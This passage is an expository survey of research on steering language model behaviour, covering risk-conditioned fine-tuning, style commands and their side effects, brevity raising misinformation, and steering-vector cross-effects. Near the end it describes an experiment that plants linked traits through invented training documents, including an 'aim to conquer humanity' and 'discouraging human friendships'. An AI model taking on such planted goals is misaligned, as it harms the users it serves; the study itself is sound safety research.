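A safety weight usually acts on average safety, which can hide rare disasters. If nine answers score 8 and a tenth scores −10, the average is still 6.2. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, built a dial, α, that sets what share of answers, counting from the worst, training focuses on. Training tries to raise the average score of that share. In the example, this average is 6.2 at α = 1 and −10 at α = 0.1, so a lower setting means more caution about rare failures. Finance calls this measure conditional value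 at risk.

Liu and colleagues trained one model at settings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the settings in between. On a harmlessness test at 0.2, it scored 8.54, close to the 8.58 scored by a model trained only for that setting. Combining the predictions of two neighbouring models gave a score of 7.20, and an untrained model with the setting in its prompt scored 0.98. The main experiments used a small model with 70 million parameters, but the team also tested models with up to 8 billion.

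The dial itself made little difference on this test. A model fixed at 0.1 scored between 8.48 and 9.14 across the four test settings, and the adjustable model scored between 8.54 and 9.19. The test measured only harmfulness, so permanent caution didn't lower a model's score, and the results don't show what users give up by choosing a cautious setting. On a film-review task that rewarded positive sentiment, the gap was larger at the 0.8 setting, where the fixed model scored 0.79 and the adjustable one scored 0.90. However, scores varied by 0.2 or more between training runs.

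### Turning a sentence into weights

Most people would struggle to choose five weights that sum to one. In *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT chooses them from a user's one-sentence instruction. The team trained a single system on randomly drawn weights to control a simulated robot that searches houses for objects. Its five rewards cover saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety, which means avoiding collisions and places where the robot could get stuck.

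ChatGPT's weights had a cosine similarity of between 0.48 and 0.61 with those chosen by experts, depending on the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. Weights inferred from 25 comparisons between pairs of recorded routes scored 0.935.

ChatGPT's scores are less impressive than they look, because equal weights on all five rewards would score at least 0.45 against any expert choice, and 0.63 against one split evenly between two rewards. Each test scenario prioritised one or two rewards, so ChatGPT's weights may have matched the experts' little better than equal weights, which ignore the sentence entirely. Yet when people judged which of two routes suited a scenario, they picked the route based on ChatGPT's weights 60% of the time, compared with 65% for weights from the comparisons. The routes evidently still reflected some of the sentence's meaning,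 perhaps because different weights can produce similar routes.

A current language model might translate instructions into weights better than the ChatGPT of 2023, but weights can't express some instructions. Someone whose child has just fallen asleep wants a quiet robot, but none of the five rewards measures noise. Hwang and colleagues treat safety as the nearest substitute. They also assume that preferences stay constant and combine as a weighted sum. Fixed weights can't express "be quiet near the bedroom", because it applies in only part of the house. They can't express "never hit anything" either, because enough reward for speed or exploration could always outweigh a collision.

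Well-chosen weights can still cause side effects. Hwang and colleagues raised safety's share of a search robot's reward weights from 0.2 to 0.5 and cut the share of each other reward from 0.2 to 0.125. The safety score rose from 0.77 to 0.83, but the score for seeing objects fell from 0.41 to 0.10 and the average search shortened from 86 steps to 52. The robot found its target in 50 of 100 searches instead of 60, though chance could explain part of that difference. The score for saving time rose to 0.927, the same as when the team prioritised time. The robot seems to have become safer partly by giving up sooner, so a user who asked for a more careful search would also have got a shorter one.

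## Commands in plain words and what else they change

A user who types "make this more formal" gives the language model only those words, with no weights or target scores. Chang and colleagues designed a rewriting test that separately scores how far the model takes the requested change and what else it changes.

### Measuring changes nobody asked for

The test uses formulas to calculate four numbers for each text. The first is reading difficulty, measured by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade a reader needs. The second is formality, which rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The third measures how varied the vocabulary is, and the fourth is the word count.

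Chang and colleagues rescaled each number so that 0 and 1 mark the ends of the middle 95% of about 8,300 ordinary texts. A length of 0 means 78 words, for example, and a length of 1 means 1,509. Every text then becomes a point in a space with four dimensions. A command asks the model to move the text from its source point, s, to a wanted point, w, and the rewrite lands at an output point, o. Writing |w − o| for the straight-line distance between two points, the three scores are:

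- steering error = |w − o|
- miscalibration = the part of that error along the requested direction, divided by the requested distance |w − s|
- orthogonality = the part of that error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved, |o − s|

Take only reading difficulty and formality, in that order. A text starts at (0.3, 0.4), and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.6, 0.4). The model's rewrite lands at (0.5, 0.6). The scores are:

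- steering error: √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22
- miscalibration: 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33
- orthogonality: 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71

The rewrite raised difficulty by only two-thirds of the requested amount, and it raised formality just as much. Orthogonality measures how much of the movement was unrequested, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movement, so equal amounts of requested and unrequested movement give 0.71 instead of 0.5.

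Because orthogonality is a proportion, it doesn't show how large a side effect is. A rewrite that barely changes the text still scores 1 if the change is entirely in the wrong direction. The score also rises when a model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for equal increases in formality and length but only formality increases, orthogonality is again 0.71, even though no other attribute changed.

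### Larger models misjudged the amount less often

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and wrote 32 requests for each, 2,048 in all. Each request named three of the four attributes. They used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and neither word for changes in between. They spread the requests evenly over the possible combinations, because real users often ask for longer, more formal text but rarely for shorter, more formal text.

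The prompts also included an explicit instruction not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural, which makes the side effects harder to excuse.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for picking a level for each attribute at random. Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Some miscalibration is unavoidable because nobody told the models how much "slightly" meant. The same problem arises when a user tells an agent to be "slightly risky".

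Side effects were hardly smaller in larger models. Among models given a single attempt, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees from the requested direction. Its typical rewrite therefore moved about as far sideways as it did in the requested direction. Chang and colleagues count all sideways movement as side effects, but each request involved three attributes, so some of it must come from changing those three in the wrong proportions.

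When requests mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make a text more formal as it made it harder to read. The formulas for scoring these qualities don't force them to rise together, since a long, rambling message full of slang can be both difficult and informal.

Models also made larger errors when a request went against the usual pattern of difficulty and formality moving together. The median error was 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when the user wanted them to move in the same direction. The gap appeared in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

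These links might reflect the source texts, in which several of the attributes rise together. To check, the team analysed rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B and removed the effects of the source text and the request. Many of the remaining links were the opposite of those in the sources, so the model probably produced some of the links itself. The team calls this analysis preliminary.

The newest models in the test were GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and o3-mini, all from the first half of 2025. Current models may well do better. But among the models tested, larger and newer ones were better mainly at judging how much to change, so general progress alone might not remove the side effects.

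### Better prompts, more attempts and retraining

Chang and colleagues then tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, starting with the wording of the prompt. Some prompts asked the model to explain its planned edits first, some suggested specific edits, such as joining short sentences, and others left out the instruction not to change anything else. Combining the last two changes reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444.

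Orthogonality, the measure of side effects, stayed high under every wording. A careful user would naturally tell the model to leave everything else alone, but in this test that instruction reduced side effects only a little, and the model also made less of the change the user requested.

Another remedy was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several versions and the one closest to the target point is kept. With four attempts, the median error of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.404, lower than that of GPT-4.1 with one. The small model could evidently produce better rewrites but rarely did so. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a defined target point and software that can measure the distance to it, and a user who asks for "slightly more warmth" doesn't define one.

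The third remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many rewrites and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The team used only reading difficulty and formality and asked for a change in one at a time, so any change in the other was a side effect and not a mistake about proportions. The table gives average scores on 1,024 requests about texts the model had not seen in training.

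| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

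Training on the whole error cut that error by 60%, but average orthogonality did not fall. The paper's text reports a drop from 0.147 to 0.121, but its table gives 0.121 for the untrained model with 128 attempts.

The untrained model's orthogonality score is low partly because the model copied the source text unchanged in 135 of the 1,024 cases, and a copy has no side effects. If every copy scored zero, the remaining rewrites averaged about 0.17, close to the trained model's 0.16. The trained model never copied, and it moved the texts much further. Its side effects were therefore probably larger in absolute terms, even though a similar proportion of the movement was unwanted.

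The last two rows of the table show how the two goals conflict. A model that makes no change scores 1 for miscalibration. The version trained only to avoid side effects scored 1.463, so it did worse on the requested attribute than if it had left the text alone. The version trained only to get the requested amount right had more than twice the orthogonality of the untrained model. Measuring only one of these scores would have made one of these two versions look successful.

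Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control the two attributes independently. Before training, orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.330 for requests that moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions and 0.216 for requests that moved them together, a gap of 0.114. Training reduced the gap to 0.005, but mostly because the score for requests that moved the attributes together worsened to 0.322. The score for requests that moved them in opposite directions improved only to 0.317.

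One request was to make a text more formal and easier to read. The untrained model replaced "i know x from high school" with a sentence beginning "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". It used longer words to make the text more formal and kept the sentences at about 22 words, so the text became harder to read. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence to 12.5 words, and the text became easier to read.

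Another request asked for less formality. The trained model added phrases such as "totally getting roasted", and the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The Flesch-Kincaid formula is:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The longer sentences raised the text's grade level by 3.9 and slightly shorter words lowered it by 1.2, so it rose from 9.9 to 12.6. Many readers would probably find the slangy version no harder than the original. A formula gives the same result every time, but readers may not notice the side effect it measures.

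### What one style word does to the others

Chang and colleagues' formulas can't measure friendliness or expertise. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge for such qualities. It also surveyed how other researchers give chatbots a style. Just over half of the 340 chatbots surveyed had a single style word in the prompt.

The paper exists in two versions, which support different claims. The original tests 12 words on three models and lets reply length vary. The revised version tests 13 words on eight models and matches reply length. It leaves out "concise", "detailed" and "short" because a model whose reply length is fixed has little room to obey them. The claim in the original title therefore rests only on the original version.

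In that version, the judge compared two replies to each message, one written with the word "concise" in the prompt and one neutral. It picked the concise reply as more expert only 25.6% of the time and as more helpful 23.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The concise replies were usually shorter, so these results can't separate the effect of style from that of having less material to judge.

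The revised version reduces this problem by giving each reply a word budget. Cho and colleagues used 200 opening messages, half practical requests and half everyday remarks. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Each prompt asked the model to show one of 13 qualities: helpful, informative, expert, professional, efficient, impartial, friendly, caring, empathetic, polite, curious, engaging or outgoing. The judge compared each styled reply with the neutral one and decided which showed more of each quality.

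There are 156 pairs of a requested word and a quality other than the one it names. On average, the judge's choices shifted 16.6 percentage points away from an even split, so the judge typically chose the styled reply about 67% or 33% of the time instead of 50%. In 55.8% of pairs, the shift was at least 10 points and statistically significant. That share ranged from 26% to 73% depending on the model and the kind of conversation, so the same word can affect few other qualities in one system and many in another.

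These percentages measure how often the judge found a difference, not how big the difference was. Because the judge could not declare a tie, a slight but consistent change could produce a large shift. The overall pattern held when GPT-5.5 rescored the replies of five models. It agreed with the original judge on 76% of individual comparisons, and the two judges' average effects had a correlation of 0.98. Cho and colleagues point out that agreement between two language models doesn't show that people would agree.

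Cross-effects can also be asymmetric. In the original version, asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient (the judge chose them 66% of the time), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. So a user can't assume that a link in one direction also holds in reverse. Ong and colleagues found that steering vectors often have asymmetric side effects too.

An obvious remedy is to also ask for the quality at risk. In the original version, Cho and colleagues took five pairs in which a style word had weakened another quality and asked for both, as in "Please be concise and expert in your response." The table shows how often the judge preferred the resulting reply to a neutral one.

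| Requested style and weakened quality | Requested style, one word | Requested style, both words | Weakened quality, one word | Weakened quality, both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert (Llama 3) | 81% | 48% | 28% | 71% |
| Efficient, helpful (Llama 3) | 53% | 39% | 29% | 95% |
| Curious, empathetic (Llama 3) | 82% | 93% | 44% | 88% |
| Engaging, impartial (Qwen3) | 98% | 99% | 30% | 48% |
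| Polite, efficient (Qwen3) | 70% | 98% | 44% | 64% |

Adding the second word always improved the weakened quality, but in two pairs it cancelled the original request. Replies meant to be concise and expert were no more concise than neutral ones, and replies meant to be efficient and helpful were less efficient than neutral ones. In the other three pairs, the requested style stayed the same or grew stronger. Reversing the two words did not remove the conflicts.

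The word "efficient" by itself barely made Llama 3's replies more efficient, at 53%, but it had a much larger side effect, cutting their helpfulness to 29%.

The revised version tests four remedies: naming both qualities, adding a steering vector, further training the model to imitate suitable replies, and further training it to favour better replies over worse ones. These remedies also weakened the requested style, so the problem isn't limited to clumsy prompts.

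### Short answers and false information

A shorter answer might seem less expert but be just as correct. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested whether asking for brevity also makes models repeat false information. It asked 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish based on satirical websites and joking forum posts.

Many of the questions assumed that a made-up story was true. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the election. The example of a bad answer described a secret agreement with Italy as fact. A model could pass by saying that the event never happened, that it knew of no such event, or that the story was satire. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it passed.

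Each model answered about 430 questions with neutral instructions or none, and about 446 with instructions to be brief. Asking for brevity significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Affected models included Mistral Large, Grok 2 and all three Claude models in the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were among the six that showed no significant effect. The effect wasn't limited to weak models, since GPT-4o was affected while the smaller GPT-4o mini also showed no significant effect.

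Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves out the nuance or justification a model needs to reject a false claim. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their instructions to be brief also varied in strength. Some asked for a concise or brief answer, while another asked for an answer "in a few words", which leaves much less room for a correction. The published result combines these instructions, so it doesn't show whether a mild request for brevity does as much harm as a strict one.

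Another weakness of the comparison is that each model apparently saw each question under only one kind of instruction, since the two groups of questions add up to the total number of satirical questions in the test. The result therefore depends on the two groups being about equally hard. With more than 400 questions in each, a random split would probably achieve this.

The 17 models are now old, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The second edition of the test added reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)* (Combessie, 2025). Giskard (2025), the company behind the test, reported that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. That finding concerns factual accuracy in general, so it doesn't settle whether short answers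 are still less accurate.

A related experiment on newer models suggests that reasoning may not solve the problem. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by asking them to list only journal articles in computer science, a field that publishes much of its work at conferences. Without reasoning, the models broke the rule in 66–75% of cases but mostly named real papers. With reasoning, they followed the rule more closely but were less accurate, and both invented more papers outright. The test used a fixed rule rather than a "more" or "less" command, and it did not involve brevity. But it shows that a newer model can follow an instruction about the form of an answer by making the answer less accurate.

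### When a side effect is a fault

Some of the shifts that Cho and colleagues counted in their 55.8% figure are probably welcome. A user who asks for a caring reply is unlikely to object if it is also more empathetic, and might be disappointed if it is not. Cho and colleagues caution that a statistically significant shift need not be large, important or unexpected.

To find unexpected side effects, the researchers used a language model to measure how close the style words are in meaning. A shift counted as unexpected only if a closely related quality became weaker or a distant one became stronger. Of the 2,496 pairs across all models and both kinds of conversation, 1,400 showed a significant shift after a strict correction for the number of tests. The shift was unexpected in 445 of these, or about 18% of all pairs.

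Closeness of meaning is only a rough guide to what users expect. "Professional" and "friendly" are related words, but Llama 3.1 8B became less friendly when asked to be professional, one of the side effects that Cho and colleagues selected for repair. Many users would expect that change, and some would want it. Closeness of meaning also explained only about 13% of the variation in the shifts.

A user can partly settle whether a side effect counts as disobedience by saying what must not change. Chang and colleagues did this in their prompts, so a model that made a text more formal but also harder to read had disobeyed, even if the two changes naturally go together. Without that instruction, the same change could be a reasonable reading of the request, because people who want a text to sound more formal often want longer words, which make it harder to read.

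It also matters whether the model could have obeyed without the side effect. Best-of-N sampling gives some evidence, because it found rewrites from the same model with smaller side effects. It is less clear whether a model could make an answer more concise without making it less expert, since Cho and colleagues suggest that an answer needs a minimum length to show expertise. Giving the same requests to human editors would help to show which side effects come from the words themselves and which come from the models. If skilled editors also lost the expertise when they shortened an answer, there would be less reason to attribute the loss to the model.

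On the satirical questions, brevity didn't force the models to repeat a false story, because the four-word answer "No such plan exists" would have passed the test.

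## How a steering vector moves several behaviours at once

Some side effects of a plain command such as "be more concise" may come from how the model interprets it. Steering vectors change the model's activations directly, without adding any words to interpret, but they also have side effects. In the three models that Ong and colleagues tested, the average vector shifted between 22 and 33 behaviours besides the one it was meant to change.

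### Building a vector and adding it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes separate activations for every token.

For each vector, Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs of prompts that differed only in calling for the behaviour or suppressing it. They recorded the activations at the last token of every prompt, in a layer near the middle of the model, and calculated:

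d = mean activations with the behaviour − mean activations without it

v = d / (length of d)

Dividing by the length keeps the direction of the difference and gives v a length of 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 1) for prompts that called for concision and (2, 5) for prompts that suppressed it. The difference would be (3, −4), which has a length of 5, so v would be (0.6, −0.8).

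While the model runs, software replaces the activations h in that layer with:

h + α × n × v

Here α is the steering strength and n is the average length of the activations in that layer. A strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the average activation. If n were 5, that vector would be (0.3, −0.4) in the example. The software adds it at every token of the prompt and the reply, and the later layers compute from the altered activations.

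The same steering strength can have very different effects in different models. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, could be steered at a strength of at most 0.06 before its text degenerated. For Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, the limit was between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the behaviour.

Some researchers use the main direction of variation among the paired differences instead of their mean, and others alter only selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews these options and chooses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

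### Measuring every vector against every behaviour

Ong and colleagues worked with Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the number before "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The 67 behaviours ranged from empathy and humour to explaining code and detecting harmful intent.

A side effect can only show up when a prompt gives the behaviour a chance to appear. A request to fix a line of code, for example, gives little occasion for empathy. The researchers therefore used 96 prompts from six kinds of situation: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline harmful requests. For each prompt and vector, they generated four replies at each of five strengths, or about 128,000 replies per model, and the LLM judge scored every one.

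They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt. The slope is the change in score per unit of steering strength. They averaged the slopes across prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the vector's usable range. If the average line for giving examples falls from 3.0 at the lowest usable strength to 2.1 at the highest, the effect is −0.9. They put these effects in a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

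The table counts only links that remained statistically significant after a correction for the thousands of comparisons.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a link | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a link, on a scale from 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Links larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Most of the links are small. The usable range runs from negative to positive strengths, so a user who starts at zero and steers in one direction would see only about half of the change. But the links are not just noise, since random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 in a small check, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

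A few links between behaviours were large, and some of those would be hard to guess. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining the policy behind a refusal raised initiative, meaning suggestions the user had not asked for, by 1.09 points, and a vector for adding security defences to code raised it by 0.92. The number of side effects also varied widely. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

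Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, shows a trade-off similar to the one in these small models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing the model's representations of positive emotions such as love and calm made it less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) but also harsher.

### One axis from terse to elaborate

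The thousands of effects follow a few shared patterns. One pattern explains about 64% of the variation in each model's matrix. It ranges from vectors that make replies short and punchy to vectors that make the model volunteer suggestions, give examples and explain background.

Under this pattern, the predicted effect is how hard the vector pushes towards elaborate answers multiplied by how strongly the measured behaviour responds to that push. A push of −2 and a response of 0.4 give a predicted effect of −0.8. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers, for instance, lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 and its score for initiative by 0.90.

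The pattern is probably not an artefact of the scoring, such as overlap between the judge's criteria. When Ong and colleagues scored ordinary replies, without steering, on the same 67 behaviours, the largest shared pattern explained at most 10% of the variation. The pattern under steering also remained just as strong when they removed the usual effect of length from the scores, so it is unlikely that the judge was simply favouring longer replies. The vectors that pushed hardest towards elaborate answers did lengthen replies the most, but the extra length apparently came with more examples and suggestions, which the judge was scoring.

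A concision dial built this way would therefore probably reduce several useful things together. A user might welcome fewer unrequested suggestions but miss the examples. Monitoring reply length would not reveal every side effect, because in 43% to 50% of the links, most of the effect lay outside this axis. In the Gemma models, that includes much of the effect on safety behaviours.

### Why perpendicular vectors can still interfere

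Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, while steering towards the second reduces the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A thorough answer may have room for caveats, whereas starting with doubts may lead the model to commit to less. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, depending on the model (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B). Nearly all of these pairs passed a stricter test that required both effects to be reliable.

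This is a problem for the usual way of guessing side effects, which is to calculate the cosine similarity between vectors. Similarity falls from 1 for vectors that point the same way to 0 for perpendicular ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule that two features can change independently only if their directions are perpendicular.

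The direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction in which the behaviour shows up, but the rule assumes they are the same. A vector comes from prompts that request a behaviour, but how much of the behaviour appears in the reply depends on what the later layers do with the activations.

Suppose again that activations consist of two numbers. Steering behaviour A adds (1, 0), and steering behaviour B adds (0, 1), so the vectors are perpendicular. The later layers produce A in proportion to the first number minus 0.3 times the second, which means that A's read-out direction is (1, −0.3). B's read-out direction is (0.4, 1). To find each effect, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

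| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering A, which adds (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.3) = 1 | 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Steering B, which adds (0, 1) | 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 | 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 1 |

Steering A raises B by 0.4, while steering B lowers A by 0.3. Cosine similarity would predict no effect in either case. It can't predict opposite effects for any pair of vectors, because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A.

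Similar vectors can also have different effects. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If a third behaviour has the read-out direction (0.6, −0.8), the vector (1, 0) raises it by 0.6, but the vector (0.8, 0.6) does not change it.

Real models show the same mismatch. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, but which version worked best varied by model, so choosing one would require measuring the side effects first.

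Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the rule directly with the Big Five personality traits. They made the five vectors perpendicular to one another and compared the model's answers under positive and negative steering. In Llama 3 8B, the openness vector moved openness by 2.9 points on a five-point scale and neuroticism by 3.0 points in the opposite direction. A language model scored the traits, and it may associate openness with calmness, which would inflate the link.

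*PERSONA* (2026) reports a more reassuring case. Its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlapped considerably (a similarity of 0.60), but steering nervousness changed carelessness less than it changed nervousness. This is only one pair of traits, and it fits the same conclusion that overlap between vectors is a poor guide to the size of a side effect.

The overlap between two vectors depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same two vectors can be almost perpendicular in one layer and strongly opposed in another. Steering at a different layer therefore changes which behaviours interfere but doesn't stop the interference.

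### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring the whole matrix takes a lot of computing, and each new vector adds another row to measure. Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict side effects from ordinary replies, without applying the vector. They needed between 1,288 and 2,039 replies per model, compared with about 128,000 for the matrix.

Their method separates pushing from reading out, as in the example with A and B. For each behaviour, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the judge's score from the activations in a later layer. The probe supplies the read-out direction, r. They also trained a map, W, that predicts the activations in that later layer from those in the layer where steering takes place. The map estimates what becomes of a push as it travels through the four or five layers in between. The forecast is:

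effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W applied to vᵢ) · rⱼ

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the layers in between halve the second number in the example, the push from steering B arrives as (0, 0.5), and its forecast effect on A is −0.15 instead of −0.3.

To test the method, the researchers treated each vector in turn as new and compared the forecast with the measured effects. The predicted and measured rankings of side effects had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predictions based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.28. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91.

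For the best-known result, Ong and colleagues took the 10% of forecasts with the largest predicted effects and checked whether the behaviour had risen or fallen as predicted.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast gives the right direction | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Cosine similarity gives the right direction | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Share of the largest real effects that the forecast flagged | 19% | 23% | 18% |
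| Right direction among those flagged large effects | 90% | 97% | 91% |

Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time, so the forecast clearly contains information. But it beats plain cosine similarity by only two to four points, which could be due to chance. A small lead is plausible even though cosine similarity must get one link wrong in every pair with opposite signs. Such pairs make up only 18% to 26% of the pairs linked both ways, so cosine similarity could still be right on up to about 90% of those links. The new method's firmer advantages are its better ranking and its ability to forecast effects on behaviours for which nobody has managed to build a working vector.

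The forecast also misses most of the largest side effects. Checking only the flagged tenth would find about a fifth of them, and checking the half with the largest predicted effects would find 62% to 69%.

Listing the five behaviours that move most on average is a cruder method than the forecast, but it is better at finding large effects. Between 42% and 54% of the listed behaviours were among the largest effects of the vector in question, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's top five. Some behaviours move easily whichever vector is in use. The identity of the measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of effects, while that of the steered behaviour explained only 5% to 15%. Making the list requires an already measured matrix of effects, but a developer who has one could check the listed behaviours first and use the forecast to judge which way they will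 move.

All these figures depend on an LLM judge, and there is little evidence that people would agree with its scores. One of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, working from draft ratings by a language model. Only four behaviours reached the correlation of 0.70 that the team had set as a pass: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. Initiative and giving examples were not among the four, although at least one of them appears in six of the nine strongest links reported for Gemma-3-4B. The two LLM judges' scores agreed, but it is uncertain whether users would notice the same changes in most of these behaviours.

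### Links that come from training text

Models may learn some links between traits from their training text. If terse writers in that text are often curt as well, a model could learn to produce the two traits together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, strengthening one trait might bring out a character who has other traits too.

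In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by deliberately linking unrelated behaviours. They invented three characters with two such behaviours each. Acaciawl, for example, loves owls and acacia trees. For each character, they trained a copy of Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 invented documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The documents described the character but gave no examples of how to answer users. After training, each copy still showed neither of its character's behaviours when asked ordinary questions.

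The researchers then steered each model towards one of its character's behaviours and checked whether the other appeared. They also tried asking for the first behaviour in a system prompt. The percentages are the share of answers that showed the other, unrequested behaviour.

| Requested behaviour | Behaviour that came with it | Steering | Steering, overlap removed | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
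| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| Interest in quantum research | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% | 47% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 70% | 60% | 45% |

Both the vector and plain words brought out the extra behaviour in the model trained on the documents, but neither did so in a model without that training. Training therefore created these links. The steering figures are the highest from a search over many layers and strengths, and many other settings showed no effect.

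The owl vector might partly be an acacia vector. To test this, Hahm and colleagues built a vector for the unrequested behaviour too and subtracted its direction from the first one, which made the two perpendicular. The column headed "overlap removed" shows that the extra behaviour still appeared. They conclude that overlap between the vectors can't fully explain the result. This doesn't prove that the vector represented only the requested behaviour, though, since the example with A and B shows that a perpendicular push can still move another behaviour.

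Links can also form between behaviours that never appear together in any document. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another entity that loves acacia trees and whose favourite city is Gumi, in South Korea. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on sample answers) to say that it preferred owls. It named Gumi as its favourite city in every test answer, although no document mentioned a preference for both owls and Gumi. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 64%. A developer searching the training text for the source of such a link would not find it in any single document.

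The experiment also found that fine-tuning the model to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck, even though fine-tuning it to talk like a duck had made it discourage friendships. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the serious tone of the sample answers discouraging friendships may have trained the model out of the duck's voice.

The invented documents linked the behaviours far more firmly than ordinary text would. For example, the instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents described anyone who prefers a different animal as also preferring a different tree. The invented documents also accounted for half of the words in this stage of training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether realistic training text has similar effects.

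Evidence about ordinary text is less direct. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often words occur together is a primary factor in how models arrange concepts such as the months of the year, but a month is much simpler than a behaviour such as caution. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the links between personality traits to correlations in training data, but they examined only the vectors and the model's answers, not the data itself.

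Other results show that side effects do not simply repeat the patterns of ordinary text. The axis from terse to elaborate was only weakly related to the main pattern in the models' unsteered replies. Chang and colleagues found something similar with plain commands. Many of the links in a model's rewrites were the opposite of those in the source texts. The links may still come from training text, but if so, the model has changed them considerably.

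### Impure vectors and shared machinery

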